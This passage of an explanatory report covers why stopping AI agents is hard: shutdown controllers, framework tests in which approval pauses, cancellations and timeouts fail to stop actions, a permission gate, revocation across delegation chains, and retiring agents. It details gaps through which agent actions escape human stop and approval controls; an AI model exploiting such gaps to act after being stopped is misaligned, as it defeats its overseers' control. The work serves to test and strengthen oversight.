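Stopping an agent can trigger an action. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Such a program can have an innocent purpose. The wholesaler might have a backup in case the purchasing agent crashes. The agent sends it a signal every minute, and after ten minutes without one, the backup orders the standard quantity of every item in low stock. If the manager ends the harness at 14:07, the backup places its orders at about 14:17. Cutting the network would have the same result if the block did not cover the backup.

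An abrupt stop can also remove the easiest way to keep a queued action from taking effect. At 14:06 the agent still had permission to cancel the queued invoice. Once the harness had stopped and the payment service rejected the agent's instructions, only someone with their own access could cancel it, and nobody did.

Lu proposes coordinated shutdown, a design for environments in which organisations test AI systems. The environment records everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions involved, where the agents cannot alter the record. When a stop condition arises, a shutdown controller uses this record to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. A task that responds to a missing signal has to be disabled before the agent stops.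 If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement takes over first.

In the wholesaler's case, the controller would first switch off the backup's automatic orders and hand stock monitoring to a member of staff. It would then cancel the invoice while it still could, stop the sub-agent, withdraw both keys and end the harness last. After the stop, a verifier independent of the shutdown software would check for running processes, pending tasks and access that still worked.

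This takes time, and the agent may continue to act while the controller works through the list. When unsafe activity has to stop immediately, Lu advises shutting the agent down without delay and checking afterwards what is still running. The controller must still disable signal-dependent tasks before the shutdown, which is feasible in an emergency only if someone has listed them in advance. Failing closed makes this problem more pressing, because an outage of a system like Control Room would stop the signals from many agents at once, with no controller to work through any list.

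Lu's article describes a design but reports no trial of it. The design depends on the quality of the task record. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything it needs to. The controller can stop only activity that the organisation still controls. A test environment may contain nearly all of an agent's work, but the wholesaler's controller could only send the supplier's portal a request to refuse a key, and would then depend on the portal's response.

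## Do the pause, cancel and timeout controls in agent software work?

These controls do not work reliably. A company can build its harness on a framework, a library of ready-made parts that often includes a pause for a person's approval, a cancel command and a time limit. For *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks. In each, he found at least one case in which an action took effect after the software had reported the run as paused, cancelled or timed out.

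### What a stop should guarantee

Khan's standard for a stop has four clauses:

1. No effect lands while the run is paused for a person's decision.
2. An action that the person rejects never happens.
3. An action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. No effect lands after the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

These clauses are Khan's interpretation of the controls' names and documentation, and the frameworks do not promise them in writing. He argues that someone who requires approval before a refund wants no refund to go out until they agree, and is not thinking about how the software schedules its work. Harmless work, such as looking up stock levels, may continue during the pause.

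### How the tests worked

Each test is a small program that runs the real framework with a scripted plan in place of the AI model. Khan defined beforehand what would count as a violation. A test tool stands in for a payment or an email and writes a log entry when the real action would become irreversible. For example, the cancel control has failed if that entry appears after the program has received the message "cancelled". Because there is no model, the same test should give the same result each time, and each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments.

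The frameworks were LangGraph (version 1.2.7), its JavaScript counterpart LangGraph.js (1.4.7), CrewAI (1.15.1), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The cancellation tests distinguish two kinds of tool. One kind runs on a worker thread, alongside the rest of the program, until it finishes. The other is asynchronous and returns control to the framework whenever it waits for something, such as a reply from a payment service.

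| What should happen | LangGraph | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a parallel branch waits during an approval pause | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No approval before actions |
| A rejection prevents that action | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No approval before actions |
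| Resuming does not repeat a completed action | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Not tested |
| Cancelling stops a tool on a worker thread | Fails | Not applicable | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cancelling stops an asynchronous tool | Holds | Fails | Not tested | Holds | Holds | Not tested |
| Nothing lands after a reported timeout | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds, but reports the timeout late |

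The failures in the first two rows both happen because the rejection comes after the action it was meant to prevent. CrewAI avoids these failures only because it asks for a person's feedback after a tool has run.

### An action runs while the manager is deciding

Suppose the wholesaler's agent wants to order 200 boxes of gloves, which requires the manager's approval, and to email the supplier that the order is coming. The failure then takes place as follows:

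1. The model requests the order and the email in the same turn.
2. The framework starts a branch of work for each of them.
3. The order's branch reaches the approval step and pauses. The pause applies only to that branch.
4. The email's branch carries on, and the mail system accepts the email.
5. The framework returns control to the harness, and the manager's screen shows "waiting for approval".
6. The manager rejects the order, but the supplier already has the email.

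The manager could not stop the email by answering faster, because it goes out before the software can accept her answer. Khan varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action took effect in all 20 runs at each setting. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived about half a second before the scripted rejection.

In Khan's tests of LangGraph, which runs branches in rounds, the pause failed only for actions scheduled in the same round as the approval. Across 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 of these actions took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval in the same branch. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026), a separate study, likewise found that LangChain's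 review feature withheld a rejected tool call when the run followed its normal route. The approval step can therefore work for the wholesaler's order but fail to hold back an email that should have waited for the same decision. The wholesaler could prevent this by placing the email after the approval.

Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel has only three options while an approval is pending. It can make every branch with an outside effect wait, which gives up much of the speed of parallel work. It can let some actions take effect before the approval. Or it can require each action to get permission from a separate component immediately before taking effect.

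An agent framework can also lose an approved action when more than one approval request is open at once. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested Google's Agent Development Kit 2.14.0 with two open requests. The framework lost an approved action when both replies arrived in one message, but not when they arrived separately. An auditor who finds a recorded approval therefore still needs evidence that the action followed.

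### An approved action happens twice

Suppose a developer writes one function that pays a deposit to the supplier and then asks the manager to approve the rest of the order. The agent pays the deposit, and the run pauses. When the manager approves, LangGraph runs the function again from its first line, so the agent pays a second deposit.

LangGraph's documentation describes this restart, so it is a design choice that developers have to work around. The OpenAI and Microsoft frameworks avoid the repetition by storing the results of completed work with the paused run, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores each step's progress. But according to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, a step that was only partly finished when the program saved its state runs again from the beginning, so developers have to make its effects safe to repeat.

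*When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* reports the same failure outside Khan's work, in a software maintenance task run in Deep Agents, a framework from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph. When one function contained both a finished file edit and an edit awaiting approval, approving the second edit repeated the first, and the program no longer compiled. When each tool call ran in its own task, the finished edit did not repeat and the program passed all 390 tests. LangGraph's documentation warns against the single-function arrangement.

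Agent software can repeat completed work after a crash even when it does not do so after an ordinary pause. In *Resume Means Resume*, an August follow-up, Khan (2026) forcibly killed running programs and then resumed them. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated work it had already recorded as complete, although the same feature did not repeat work after an approval pause. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed actions after restoring a saved run, contrary to its documentation.

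The follow-up also tested what happens when several processes pick up the same approval, which can occur if a company runs several copies of its harness for reliability. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action once, so three copies would have placed one approved order three times. Two processes on separate machines also duplicated the action in all ten attempts. The approval log could still show a single decision by the manager, so an auditor also has to count the orders at the supplier's portal. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in shared storage first, so that only one can use it.

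### Work survives a cancellation

Cancelling a run may stop the code that is waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. For example, the agent's payment tool might run on a worker thread and need four seconds to prepare and submit a payment. If the manager cancels the run one second after the tool starts, the framework stops waiting and reports the run as cancelled, but the thread continues, and the payment service accepts the payment three seconds later.

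All five Python frameworks failed this test. LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed when Khan rewrote the same tool as asynchronous code, because Python can interrupt such code at the points where it waits. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt an asynchronous operation that has started. So whether the cancel button works can depend on the programming language and on how a developer wrote one tool, and the manager cannot see either on her screen.

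Other frameworks also allow work to continue. *Airlock* (2026) lists the built-in controls of several agent frameworks. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel 1.45.0, agents that have already received messages continue after a cancellation, and the framework finishes processing the current message. According to the same list, CrewAI 1.15.28, a newer release than the one Khan tested, has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and on the number of iterations.

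A framework could at least report more precisely what a cancellation did. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes controls for cancelling an agent immediately, after the model's current reply, or after all current tool calls have finished. The result shows whether the cancellation succeeded, whether the software stopped waiting for a safe point and interrupted the run, or whether the agent had already finished. An auditor could use this to distinguish a run that someone stopped from one that ended by itself. But the documentation describes what the controls are meant to do, and Khan did not test this framework.

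### Work lands after a timeout

A timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock, and it can leave the same kind of work running. This is more dangerous if someone assumes a timeout means the action failed. If the wholesaler's payment tool times out after 30 seconds and a clerk pays the invoice by hand, the original payment may still go through a few seconds later, paying the invoice twice.

The frameworks differ more on timeouts than on any other control. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan added one in the surrounding program, and actions still took effect after the limit expired. This result applies to a common way of using the frameworks rather than to a feature they provide. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the timeout test. The OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly and rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt,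 so the developer finds out about the problem before the agent runs.

CrewAI passed the test as Khan defined it, because it reported the timeout only after the late action was complete. But the caller had to wait past the deadline, and the action still took effect. Setting a 30-second limit therefore does not guarantee that the agent will do nothing after 30 seconds.

Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a system for workflows that must survive crashes. Temporal did not repeat completed work, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and work could take effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal documents that cancellation requires the tool's cooperation. When Khan's tool sent Temporal regular signals that let it detect the cancellation, the tool stopped before its action took effect.

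### How often this happens

The approval failure can happen only when the model requests a consequential action and something else in the same turn. Khan ran models on ten invented tasks, 100 times per task, and counted the turns that combined the consequential action with a harmless lookup. He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three most susceptible tasks to see whether the action took effect during the pause.

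| Model family | Share of runs with such a plan, ten tasks | Actions during the pause, three susceptible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 runs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 runs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 runs |

The shares cover only runs in which the model called the consequential tool. They also depend on how Khan accessed the model. Llama's share was close to zero through an intermediary service and 8 per cent through another provider. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

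In total, 215 of the 1,200 live runs failed, or about 18 per cent. This isn't an estimate for companies in general, because Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to produce the triggering plan. His test program also put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, so every such plan led to a failure. He acknowledges that this was close to what the earlier tests predicted. The main uncertainty is how often models produce such plans in ordinary work.

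In more natural tasks, models seem to rarely combine a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the same turn. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations for a shop and an airline. The model requested a consequential action in 71 of those turns, never alongside a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. However, GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, while Claude never did. An approval step on one of those changes might not hold back the others.

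Whether a model requests several actions at once depends heavily on the type of task. When Khan wrote tasks of two independent actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. According to τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of its 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. "Order the gloves and tell the warehouse" is the same kind of task, so the wholesaler should not rely on the model to do one thing at a time.

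Khan also found 13 public reports from users of the frameworks. Six concern repeated work, five concern parallel approvals, and two concern runs that continued after a cancellation. The five approval reports show that the frameworks mishandled several open approvals, but none describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding. The reports also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many failures went unnoticed.

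### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, a program called SoundGate, makes each action get permission just before it happens. It runs separately from the framework. Before a tool sends, pays or orders anything, it submits the action to the gate with an identifier for the run, a name for the action, and a note of whether a person must approve it. The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
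2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it. Only then does the tool carry it out.

The framework can still schedule work badly, but the tool cannot complete its action without a release. A worker thread that keeps running after a cancellation can prepare a payment, but the gate blocks the payment. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs described above with the gate, no action took effect during the pause. The gate also prevented the failures he had found in all six frameworks.

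All of this depends on every effect passing through the gate. A developer has to add a wrapper of about 22 lines of Python and then route every consequential tool through it. Finding all of those tools in a large program is harder, and one forgotten email tool would bypass the gate unnoticed. Khan therefore also tested operating system rules that let a tool's process connect only to the gate. A forgotten email tool then fails with an error instead of sending its email. These rules do not cover tools that act through shared files or memory, so those tools need further restrictions.

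The gate blocks a repeated payment only if the action has the same name as before. If the framework generates a new name each time it runs the function, the gate treats the repeat as a new payment. Basing the name on the invoice number would avoid this.

The gate could have stopped only one of the wholesaler's two late events on Tuesday. If the manager had cancelled the run at 14:06, the gate would have refused the sub-agent's confirmation at 14:20, as long as the sub-agent used the same gate under the same run. It would not have stopped the payment at 16:00, because the agent had already submitted that invoice at 13:50.

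The gate added little delay in tests. On one workstation, a decision took a median of about 53 microseconds when the gate kept its records in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it saved each decision to disk before returning it. In 20 simulated shop conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations lasting more than half a minute. A larger drawback is that the gate fails closed, as Control Room does, so actions have to wait whenever the gate is unavailable.

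Khan checked a model of the gate's rules mathematically, and compared the model with the program over 12 million random operations without finding a difference. Checks during development had exposed two bugs, one of which could release an action twice. The model check and the comparison are good evidence that the gate follows its rules, but they can't show that a company has connected every tool to it. The gate also keeps a log outside the harness, which could help an auditor.

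### Replies, fixes and replications

Khan wrote both *Stop Means Stop* and its follow-up, so the second paper is not an independent replication. He has offered reviewers the code and raw results of the first paper and plans to publish them once a journal or conference accepts it. His tests cover open-source software that he could run himself, not agent services that run on a provider's computers. Nearly all the tests used a log entry in place of a real outside effect.

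Evidence from other people supports some of the failure reports, including the repeated file edit and a bug Khan reported in how LangGraph saves its progress. According to LangChain's documentation, the "sync" setting saves every checkpoint (a record from which a run can resume) before the next step starts. Khan found that if the program crashed during the save, one computer would repeat the finished work and another would not. Several other developers reproduced the duplication, and maintainers or users have proposed three fixes.

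LangGraph's maintainers have also acknowledged part of the approval problem. One of them opened a request to handle several simultaneous approvals properly, and Khan found that it was still open. The maintainers had accepted a partial fix for single approvals and closed three related bugs in January 2026. Khan leaves the maintainers to decide whether the remaining behaviour is a fault or a design choice.

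New releases can introduce faults or fix them. In the follow-up, Khan tested five LangGraph releases from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9 and found one fault in all of them. If someone returned to an earlier approval and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the new answer but continued with the old one. An auditor who found the saved rejection could wrongly conclude that the action had not gone ahead. Two other bugs appeared in the 1.1 series and were gone by 1.2.9. A test of the wholesaler's cancel button is therefore evidence only for the framework version and tool code tested.

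Even when the software version stays the same, one successful test is weak evidence because some failures depend on timing. Joshi reports that one stop test of his own harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause. He also lists a known fault in which an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, and clicking "Allow" still runs the action. He recommends testing a stop in every phase of the agent's work, including while it waits to retry a failed request. He repeats the test thirty times in the two phases most prone to timing errors, when an approval request is open and when slow custom code is running.

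## How is permission withdrawn from work the agent has already handed on?

A company can revoke a credential, let it expire, or cut off an agent that its own agent delegated work to. Each of these can leave work running at another service, even if the pause and cancel controls in the company's own software work perfectly. To show that a withdrawn permission can have no further effect, the company needs evidence from every service that might still act on it, including a list of what each service accepted before the withdrawal. A preprint from September 2026 proposes a way to collect this evidence, but its authors have evaluated it only on a small test suite of their own.

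### Revocation, expiry and delegation chains

Many services control access through OAuth, a standard under which an issuing server gives software a token with limited rights to an account. When the manager revokes the purchasing agent's token, the issuing server marks only that token as invalid. A service that stores the results of earlier checks may still accept the token for a while, as OpenAI's engines may do with a stopped job. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the OAuth revocation standard allows for a withdrawal reaching some servers later than others.

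Giving keys a short expiry limits the delay without requiring anyone to contact each service. Suppose the sub-agent's key lasts five minutes, and the issuer renews it only while the manager's permission stands. If renewal had stopped at 14:06 on Tuesday, the key would have expired by 14:11, nine minutes before the sub-agent confirmed its order at the supplier's portal. But an outage at the issuer would also lock the sub-agent out within five minutes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, accept an expiry as evidence of a stop only if the clock is trustworthy and the time limit also covers any work that resulted from using the key.

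That second condition matters because agents pass permission on. The manager authorises the purchasing agent, which authorises the sub-agent, forming a delegation chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes credentials with signed limits that prevent a sub-agent from gaining broader rights than it received. But the sub-agent's key can still remain valid after the purchasing agent's token stops working. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would make revoking a credential also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. If ending the agent's work entirely would cause a large loss, the company could narrow the agent's permissions instead.

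Even that would not recall a request that a service has already accepted. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant queues an approved report for delivery, and someone then withdraws the approval. Checking the assistant's original request finds nothing wrong, because the approval was still valid at that point. The wholesaler's queued invoice is a similar case.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A is a request

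An agent can also ask another organisation's software to cancel a task. Two common protocols for this are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. According to Zhu and Wang, who consulted both specifications on 12 September 2026, neither protocol guarantees that the work behind a cancelled task has ended. MCP's draft extension for long tasks, dated 28 July 2026, treats cancellation as a status change that takes effect eventually. A2A version 1.0.0 provides for an attempt to cancel.

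Zhu and Wang consider this the right design, since no protocol can promise to reverse remote work that has passed the point of no return. The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has got. If the task has only been proposed, the supplier's agent can often discard it. Once the agent has accepted the task, it may have put a job in a queue that survives a restart. Once it is working on the task, it may have given credentials to other agents, and near the end the order may go through before the cancellation takes effect.

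An auditor who finds "cancelled" in an MCP or A2A log therefore has evidence that the other side accepted the request or tried to act on it. A log entry showing only that the wholesaler sent a stop instruction is weaker evidence. Abak (2026) notes in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* that such an entry does not establish that every service received or applied the instruction. A missing acknowledgement does not prove that a service failed to receive or apply it, because the reply may have been lost. Abak's document has no official status. It is a draft that Abak submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

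### Three confirmations and a late order

Zhu and Wang use a counterexample to show why several confirmations together can still be insufficient. In the wholesaler's case, it could explain the order at 14:20. Suppose purchasing uses the sub-agent to confirm orders for stock and the warehouse uses it to confirm orders for pallets, so it has permission from both departments.

1. At 13:55 the purchasing agent reserves 200 boxes of gloves at the supplier's portal. It also puts a job in the sub-agent's queue to turn the reservation into an order.
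2. At 14:06 the manager withdraws purchasing's permission. The harness confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the purchasing agent's token, and the purchasing agent's process ends.
3. At 14:20 the sub-agent takes the job from its queue and confirms the order for gloves.

All three confirmations at 14:06 were true, but none of them covered the queue.

Cutting off the sub-agent would have prevented the order, but it would also have stopped the warehouse from ordering pallets, which nobody asked for. If the sub-agent is left running, it still has valid permission from the warehouse, and the job for gloves could go through on that permission even though the warehouse never authorised it. A correct withdrawal has to end everything that relies on purchasing's permission and leave the warehouse's work intact.

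### Removing too much or too little

The wholesaler first has to work out which agents should lose their permission. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats delegation as a graph in which each link is one agent authorising another. It assumes an agent keeps its permission while at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the wholesaler's management.

In the following graph, management authorises the purchasing agent (P) and the warehouse agent (W). Both can authorise the shared sub-agent (S), which authorises a booking agent (C) at a courier company.

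| Links into S | Link withdrawn | Who should lose permission | What a simpler method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| P→S and W→S | P→S | Nobody | Revoking the whole branch below P→S removes S and C, which is too much |
| P→S only | P→S | S and C | Revoking only within the wholesaler removes S and misses C, which is too little |
| P→S and W→S | Both at once | S and C | Assessing each link separately removes nobody, which is too little |

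The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Software that checks the loss of P→S and W→S separately may wrongly show each time that S keeps its permission through the other, although S has lost both.

The correct rule compares the graph before and after the withdrawal. If G is the graph, e is the withdrawn link and reach(G) is the set of agents with a path from a trusted starting point, the agents that lose permission are

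T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". In other words, find everyone who had a path, remove the link, and revoke those who no longer have one. To withdraw several links, software has to remove them all before it looks for the remaining paths.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of workflows built in LangGraph. Their rule preserved the shared agent's permission in all 320 cases where revoking the whole branch would have wrongly removed it. In 200 random graphs, revoking the whole branch removed too much for 63.5 to 100 per cent of the links tested, depending on how they chose the links. They describe these graphs as stress tests, so the percentages do not measure how often companies would have this problem.

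The rule would be wrong for a company that requires both departments to approve the sub-agent's work, because withdrawing either link should then end the permission. VERA also does not specify how each service is notified of a withdrawal or what happens to jobs already in a queue.

### Closing every path from one permission

Zhu and Wang's protocol for the queued jobs is meant to establish that one source of permission, which they call a root, can no longer cause a new effect at any service on a stated list. It would work as follows if the manager withdrew purchasing's permission.

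1. **Retire the permission.** The company records in a permanent ledger that purchasing's current permission has ended. From then on nobody can issue, extend or pass on anything under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under the permission.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** The ledger shows which permission each job actually used. The glove job used purchasing's, so it has to end unless someone moves it to the warehouse's permission. Moving it requires a new authorisation check for exactly the same operation, and leaves a receipt. A job that needed permission from both departments cannot continue.
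3. **Install a fence at each service.** The service checks for the retired permission at the last moment before it commits itself to an effect.
4. **Account for every item and every message in transit.** Each service lists its open jobs, timers, reservations and derived credentials, and closes them. For anything it accepted before its fence, it issues a receipt. Every message between services has a unique number, and the sender's record must match exactly one final response, such as an acceptance or a refusal.
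5. **Combine the signed statements.** Each service signs a statement of what it found. A verifier checks that all the statements concern the same withdrawal, cover the whole list and agree with each other.
6. **Return one of three outcomes.** "Quiescent" means that the permission has no remaining path to a new effect. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier found something still open or an effect accepted after a fence. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

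Reports from individual services are not enough to show that no work remains, because a job may be in transit when the services check their queues. Suppose the purchasing agent's server reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends the glove job, and the sub-agent's server reports an empty incoming queue just before the job arrives. Both reports are accurate, but the job still exists. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received wouldn't be safe either, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out. The protocol therefore matches individual message numbers.

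These outcomes correspond to the audit verdicts supported, contradicted and undecidable. If a job is known to be open, that determines the outcome even when evidence is missing elsewhere. The protocol never changes either negative outcome to "quiescent" just because time has passed, retries have run out or an agent claims to have stopped.

If the supplier's portal had installed its fence at 14:10, it would have refused the glove order at 14:20 but still accepted the warehouse's order for pallets. A glove order accepted at 14:08 would have stood, with a receipt. The protocol allows for a delay before each fence is installed because the company cannot install fences at every service at the same time.

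A service could therefore take three hours to install its fence, accept purchases throughout, and still receive a valid certificate, as long as it issued a receipt for each purchase. To verify the wholesaler's fifteen-minute rule, the auditor would need to check separately when each fence took effect.

The certificate also concerns the decision to allow an effect, which can come long before the effect. If the payment service makes its final decision when it accepts an invoice into its queue, the invoice from 13:50 counts as accepted before the fence. The verifier could then return "quiescent" at 15:00, and the money would still leave at 16:00. If the service checks permission again when it runs the batch, the fence blocks the payment. An auditor therefore has to know when each service makes its final decision before using a certificate as evidence that no money left the account. Zhu and Wang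 also state that a certificate does not mean that every process is idle, that the business task is finished or that anyone has reversed earlier effects.

### What the 17 tests show

Zhu and Wang built a single-computer version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. The key comparison used an effect that a worker process had already scheduled. In each case the worker confirmed a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

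| What happened after the effect was scheduled | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation, and the permission retired without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, the permission retired and a fence installed | 2 | Refused in both |

The effect and the order of events were otherwise the same, so the fence explains the difference. The fence also worked in one case where the program restarted and another where a second process had loaded the old permission before the withdrawal. The remaining cases included two with missing evidence, which correctly ended as indeterminate, and one where a job properly moved to another department's permission.

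All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker agreed on each one. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message so that it was sent after the withdrawal, and the checker rejected all 44. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so the checker could detect the changes only from events that made no sense.

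These results are good evidence that software can follow the rules consistently, and that the program did so in the situations Zhu and Wang thought of. But they wrote the protocol, the cases, the expected outcomes and the checker themselves, so a misunderstanding could affect all four. The tested actions only wrote harmless records to a file. No outside service took part, so labels such as "MCP" and "A2A" in the tests refer only to types of service. Zhu and Wang also argue that revoking a token or ending a process is insufficient, but they did not run either as a separate comparison.

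The mathematical proof covers more situations than the tests, but it holds only under stated assumptions. The hardest one for a company to meet is that the list of services is complete. If the purchasing agent opened an account with a second supplier and nobody added that supplier to the list, the verifier could return "quiescent" while the supplier was still accepting orders.

### When a revocation arrives but nobody enforces it

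*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* provides evidence from separate, networked computers. Lifei Liu, Haoran Yu and Danping Zhang divide a revocation into six stages and tested what happens when it stalls after the fourth. Liu and Yu also co-wrote VERA, so the two papers do not come from independent groups.

The test used 16 rented cloud computers, eight of which acted as gateways that check an agent's permission before passing on its tool calls. Keycloak, a widely used open-source program for managing logins and permissions, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to inform four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else working.

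| Stage | What it establishes | With the blocked connection |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Reached |
| Queued | A message is ready to send | Reached |
| Acknowledged | The receivers have confirmed its arrival | Reached |
| Stored | The receivers have checked and saved it | Reached |
| Enforced | Every gateway refuses the permission and has sent a receipt | Four of eight gateways |
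| Effects prevented | No effect occurs at any gateway during a set period | 112 effects |

The four gateways that the revocation had not reached allowed 112 of 225 test calls, and every allowed call created a real file or database entry. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of 16 computers. No call got through when the connection was working. About 50 per cent of calls were allowed because one receiver served half the gateways, so the figure is not an estimate of how often revocations fail.

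The researchers also tried this with a working agent on ten tasks involving files and databases. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, all of which failed. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls across 20 runs, which caused 145 changes. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and completed its task in only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs. The test therefore shows that a real agent can use a revoked permission, but not how often a more capable agent would.

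A second delivery route might not help. In a related test, Keycloak marked the message as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, so a receiver that later asked for outstanding messages would not have got it again. Liu and colleagues suggest starting repairs from missing gateway receipts instead.

An auditor needs to know which of the six stages of a revocation the record establishes. Researchers constructed eight cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that accepted a stored message as proof of completion was wrong in seven cases. A rule that accepted receipts from all gateways was still wrong in five, because some effects had already occurred or the evidence about them was missing. The researchers' program, which also requires evidence about effects, made no mistakes, though they had chosen the cases themselves. The program also keeps a violation on record when a gateway's receipt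 arrives late. Its verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period chosen in advance.

### Services that cannot be certified as stopped

Some services can't provide the evidence these methods need. Zhu and Wang show that a service can't be certified as stopped if it offers no reliable way to query its open work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Suppose the supplier's portal accepts jobs through a web form and replies only "received". It may have discarded the wholesaler's glove order, or it may process the order tonight. The wholesaler's records are the same either way, so analysing them can't show whether the order will be processed.

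The verdict must remain "indeterminate" until the supplier provides more evidence. The same applies when a service remains unreachable, even if it normally issues receipts. The wholesaler can still limit the damage, for instance by asking its bank to block payments to that supplier or by phoning to cancel the order. It should record these measures separately, because a blocked payment doesn't show that the order has been cancelled.

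Withdrawing permission is easier to arrange before the agent hands on any work. The wholesaler could ask each supplier whether it can list an agent's pending orders, refuse the agent's key from a given moment and confirm the final state of each order. If a supplier can do none of these, the wholesaler could let the agent prepare orders for that supplier but have a person submit them.

### Retiring an agent for good

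When a company replaces an agent, it has to remove the agent's identity as well as its current access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all the permissions attached to it. After revocation alone, the agent may still have a registration and trusted relationships with other services. If a supplier's portal still lists an old purchasing agent as an approved buyer, a new key issued by mistake could make the agent work again. De-provisioning would remove the agent from that list and transfer or shut down anything it owned, such as a stored file or a scheduled report.

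Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) concerns the evidence for this final step. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's framework covers four areas and compares the evidence in each with a definition of closure set beforehand. For the wholesaler, the evidence could include the following:

- **Authority:** refusals of the old agent's keys, and its removal from each supplier's list of approved buyers.
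- **Execution:** a check that no process, timer or sub-agent is still working for it.
- **Commitments:** the final status of every order and payment it started.
- **Operational state:** what happened to its memory, settings and saved instructions.

Lee's framework checks evidence that others submit, but it does not shut anything down itself. Zhu and Wang see their protocol as a way to produce some of that evidence, mainly about permissions and accepted work.

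*AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can keep influencing decisions and behaviour after it is removed. For example, a buyer at the wholesaler might keep using reorder quantities the old agent chose. The paper proposes a decommissioning protocol with measurable indicators, partly to avoid "paper compliance", where the documents look complete but the controls don't work. Nobody has yet validated those indicators. For the wholesaler, a signed form saying the agent is retired would be much weaker evidence than a portal rejecting the agent's old key and an order list with nothing left open.

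## How can anyone check that an agent has stopped using data?

An auditor can check whether an agent has stopped using the copies of data that a company has listed and controls. For copies at other companies, the auditor mostly has to rely on those companies' own records. If someone has trained a model on the data, no test yet gives an outsider reliable proof that the data no longer influences the model.

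Suppose the wholesaler also runs a sales agent, which texts offers to customers who are likely to run low on supplies. A guesthouse owner agreed to let the agent use her mobile number and order history for this. At 09:00 on a Monday, she withdraws her consent. The wholesaler still needs her invoices for its accounts, so it can't delete everything about her. It has to stop the agent from using any copy of her record for offers.

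### One record in eight places

| Place | What "stop using" means | A record that would show it | What nobody can see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
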